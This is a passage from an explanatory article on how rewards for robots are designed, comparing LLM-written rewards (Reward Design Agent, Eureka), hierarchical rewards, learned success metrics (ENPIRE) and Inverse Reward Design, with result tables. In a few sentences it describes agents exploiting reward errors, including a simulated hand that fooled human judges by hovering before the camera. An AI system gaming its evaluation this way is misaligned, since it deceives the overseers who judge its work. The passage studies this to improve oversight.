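3. It examines images and reward values from recorded attempts, gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score.
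4. The reward with the highest average score wins, and the model revises the subtasks and the code to correct the faults it found.

In the package task, the model detected the leaning robot's weak hand contact and scaled the reward for moving the box forward by the contact value of the weaker hand. If one hand has a contact value of 0.8 and the other 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of the full reward for forward movement. Over the five rounds, the alignment score, which measures how well the behaviour follows the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka's robot scored 0.28.

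Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on the same robot-arm and humanoid tasks as the hand-written rewards:

| Tasks | Method | Alignment score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Robot arm | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Humanoid | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Eureka | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The gain in alignment on the humanoid tasks came with a lower success rate. The two measures use different scales: a robot that walks correctly to the package but never delivers it can earn a partial alignment score but no success. In a separate test on two tasks, adding the analysis of recordings to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The analysis evidently helps the model repair the reward, even when measured by success rate.

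The alignment scores come from GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each agent four times. A different model, GPT-5, guided the search, but OpenAI made both, so they may make the same mistakes. Human raters would provide a more independent test.

People still have to write the instruction, and its wording determines what counts as success. If Lee and colleagues had asked the robot only to deliver the package, throwing it would have fully satisfied the instruction. The model's visual recognition adds a new source of error, and they acknowledge that it is unreliable for fine details. An agent can exploit such errors. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to fool human judges by hovering between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

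### Instructions that a reward cannot express

Some clear instructions can't be written as a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a household robot has to carry apples and eggs to the sink, alternating between the two. If the state lists where everything is but not what the robot delivered last, the robot may need to deliver an apple on one occasion and an egg on another, even though the state is the same. The reward for delivering an apple would be the same both times.

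*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write two rewards. One scores the choice of the next subtask, given the state and the previous subtask, so it can encourage a robot to alternate between subtasks. The other scores each action, given the state and the current subtask, so it can keep the robot away from a stool while the robot is carrying an egg.

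They compared this design with a single reward that depends on state and action, using GPT-4o to write 24 candidates for each version. The table includes only candidates whose agents still finished the task and shows the share of those that reached the highest possible combined score on the task and the extra wishes.

| Task | What people asked for | Two rewards | Single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
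| Rescue supplies | Finish one type before starting another; avoid danger zones while carrying | 69% | 12.5% |
| Apples and eggs | Alternate; avoid a stool while handling eggs | 62.5% | 0% |
| Salad | Chop the ingredients in a given order | 93% | 10% |

In the first two tasks, the single reward was bound to do badly because it had no access to the previous subtask. Adding a variable for the last item delivered might have removed much of its disadvantage. The salad task is better evidence for the method. A single reward could have expressed the chopping order, but only one candidate did so correctly, because the reward had to compute from detailed coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping. Thirty people rated videos from two of the tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. The agents with two rewards averaged 4.64 against 3.46 on the rescue task, and 4.47 against 1.70 on the salad task.

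People still supply the task reward, the list of subtasks, a reward for completing each subtask, and the wishes. They also sort the wishes into those about which subtask to do and those about how to do it. During the search, the system checks only whether agents complete the subtasks and the task. If the language model misinterprets a wish, the reward it writes can still pass this check, so a person has to watch the agent to catch the mistake.

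### Labelled successes and failures

On a real robot, even a simple metric is hard to compute because no simulator supplies the exact position of every object. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026), coding agents build the metric from examples. People record a few minutes of successes and failures, label them, and set targets for speed, precision (the share of reported successes that are real) and recall (the share of real successes that are reported).

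The agents then write a program that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For fastening a zip tie, the program locates the strap and the head in images from two cameras and checks in both views that the strap passes through the head. The second camera prevents the program from rewarding failures that look like successes from one side, and the check takes less than 150 milliseconds. For inserting a pin, the program combines the camera image with the depth of the pin and the force on the gripper. The agents may study their program's errors on the labelled test recordings, but they cannot train on the recordings or change how the scores are calculated.

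Labelling the recordings takes a person only a few minutes, but the precision measured on them can be misleading. Suppose a program recognises 95% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. On recordings of 100 successes and 100 failures, it reports 95 real successes and 5 false ones, so its precision is 95%. If an untrained robot then succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts, the program reports 19 real successes and 49 false ones, and its precision falls to 28%. Most of the robot's rewards are then for failures, and if one kind of failure is consistently accepted as a success, the robot may learn to repeat it. People therefore need to keep checking a sample of the reported successes as the robot's behaviour changes.

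With these metrics, the coding agents developed policies that reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. Here too, people decided what counts as success. Xiao and colleagues allow the robot eight retries because they want to measure how well it recovers from mistakes. If the attempts were independent, a 44% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 99% within eight attempts. Measuring success over several attempts is sensible if a failed attempt does no harm, but not if it bends the pin.

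### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these proposals try to give the search a better target. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that the designer will leave something out, and has the robot infer what the designer might have meant. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that should reach its destination quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer has tested the reward only on maps of dirt and grass, so it doesn't account for the lava that the robot later encounters.

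The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain on the robot's route. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. Let w be a possible set of true weights, and φ the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The probability that w is what the designer wants is then proportional to

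P(w) × exp(β w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot takes the written reward into account. The exponential is large if the written reward leads to behaviour that is good according to w. The constant β represents the designer's skill. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Each of those rewards requires a new plan, so the program has to approximate the sum.

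The training map has no lava, so every possible route has a lava count of zero. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on either the exponential or Z(w). If the robot began by treating all lava weights as equally likely, it still does, even though the written reward gives lava a weight of zero.

This uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only if it plans cautiously. Suppose the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes six steps, two of them through lava, and a detour on dirt takes ten. The robot considers three possible weights for lava:

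| Weight on each lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| −5 | 4 | 10 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally uses the middle row and drives through the lava. Averaging the three rows leads to the same choice, because the lava route averages 14 and the detour averages 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare each route's worst case, which is 4 for the lava and 10 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

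They tested this on random maps, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots that used the inference entered lava much less often than those that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robots had no label for lava and received each square as 50 numbers. The robot using the inference still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first assigned every square to a known type of terrain. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The inference became harder because the designer's reward depended on the classifier's output, which a weighted sum of the 50 numbers can only approximate.

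The designer still has to write a reward, say where it was tested, and provide features that can distinguish what matters. The method also depends on the reward working well in those test environments, and many of the experts' rewards for Hungry-Thirsty did not. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. A reward search could do something similar with its task metric. If two candidate rewards lead to similar success rates, but one trains the robot to push the package and the other trains it to throw the package, the program could show a person both recordings before choosing.
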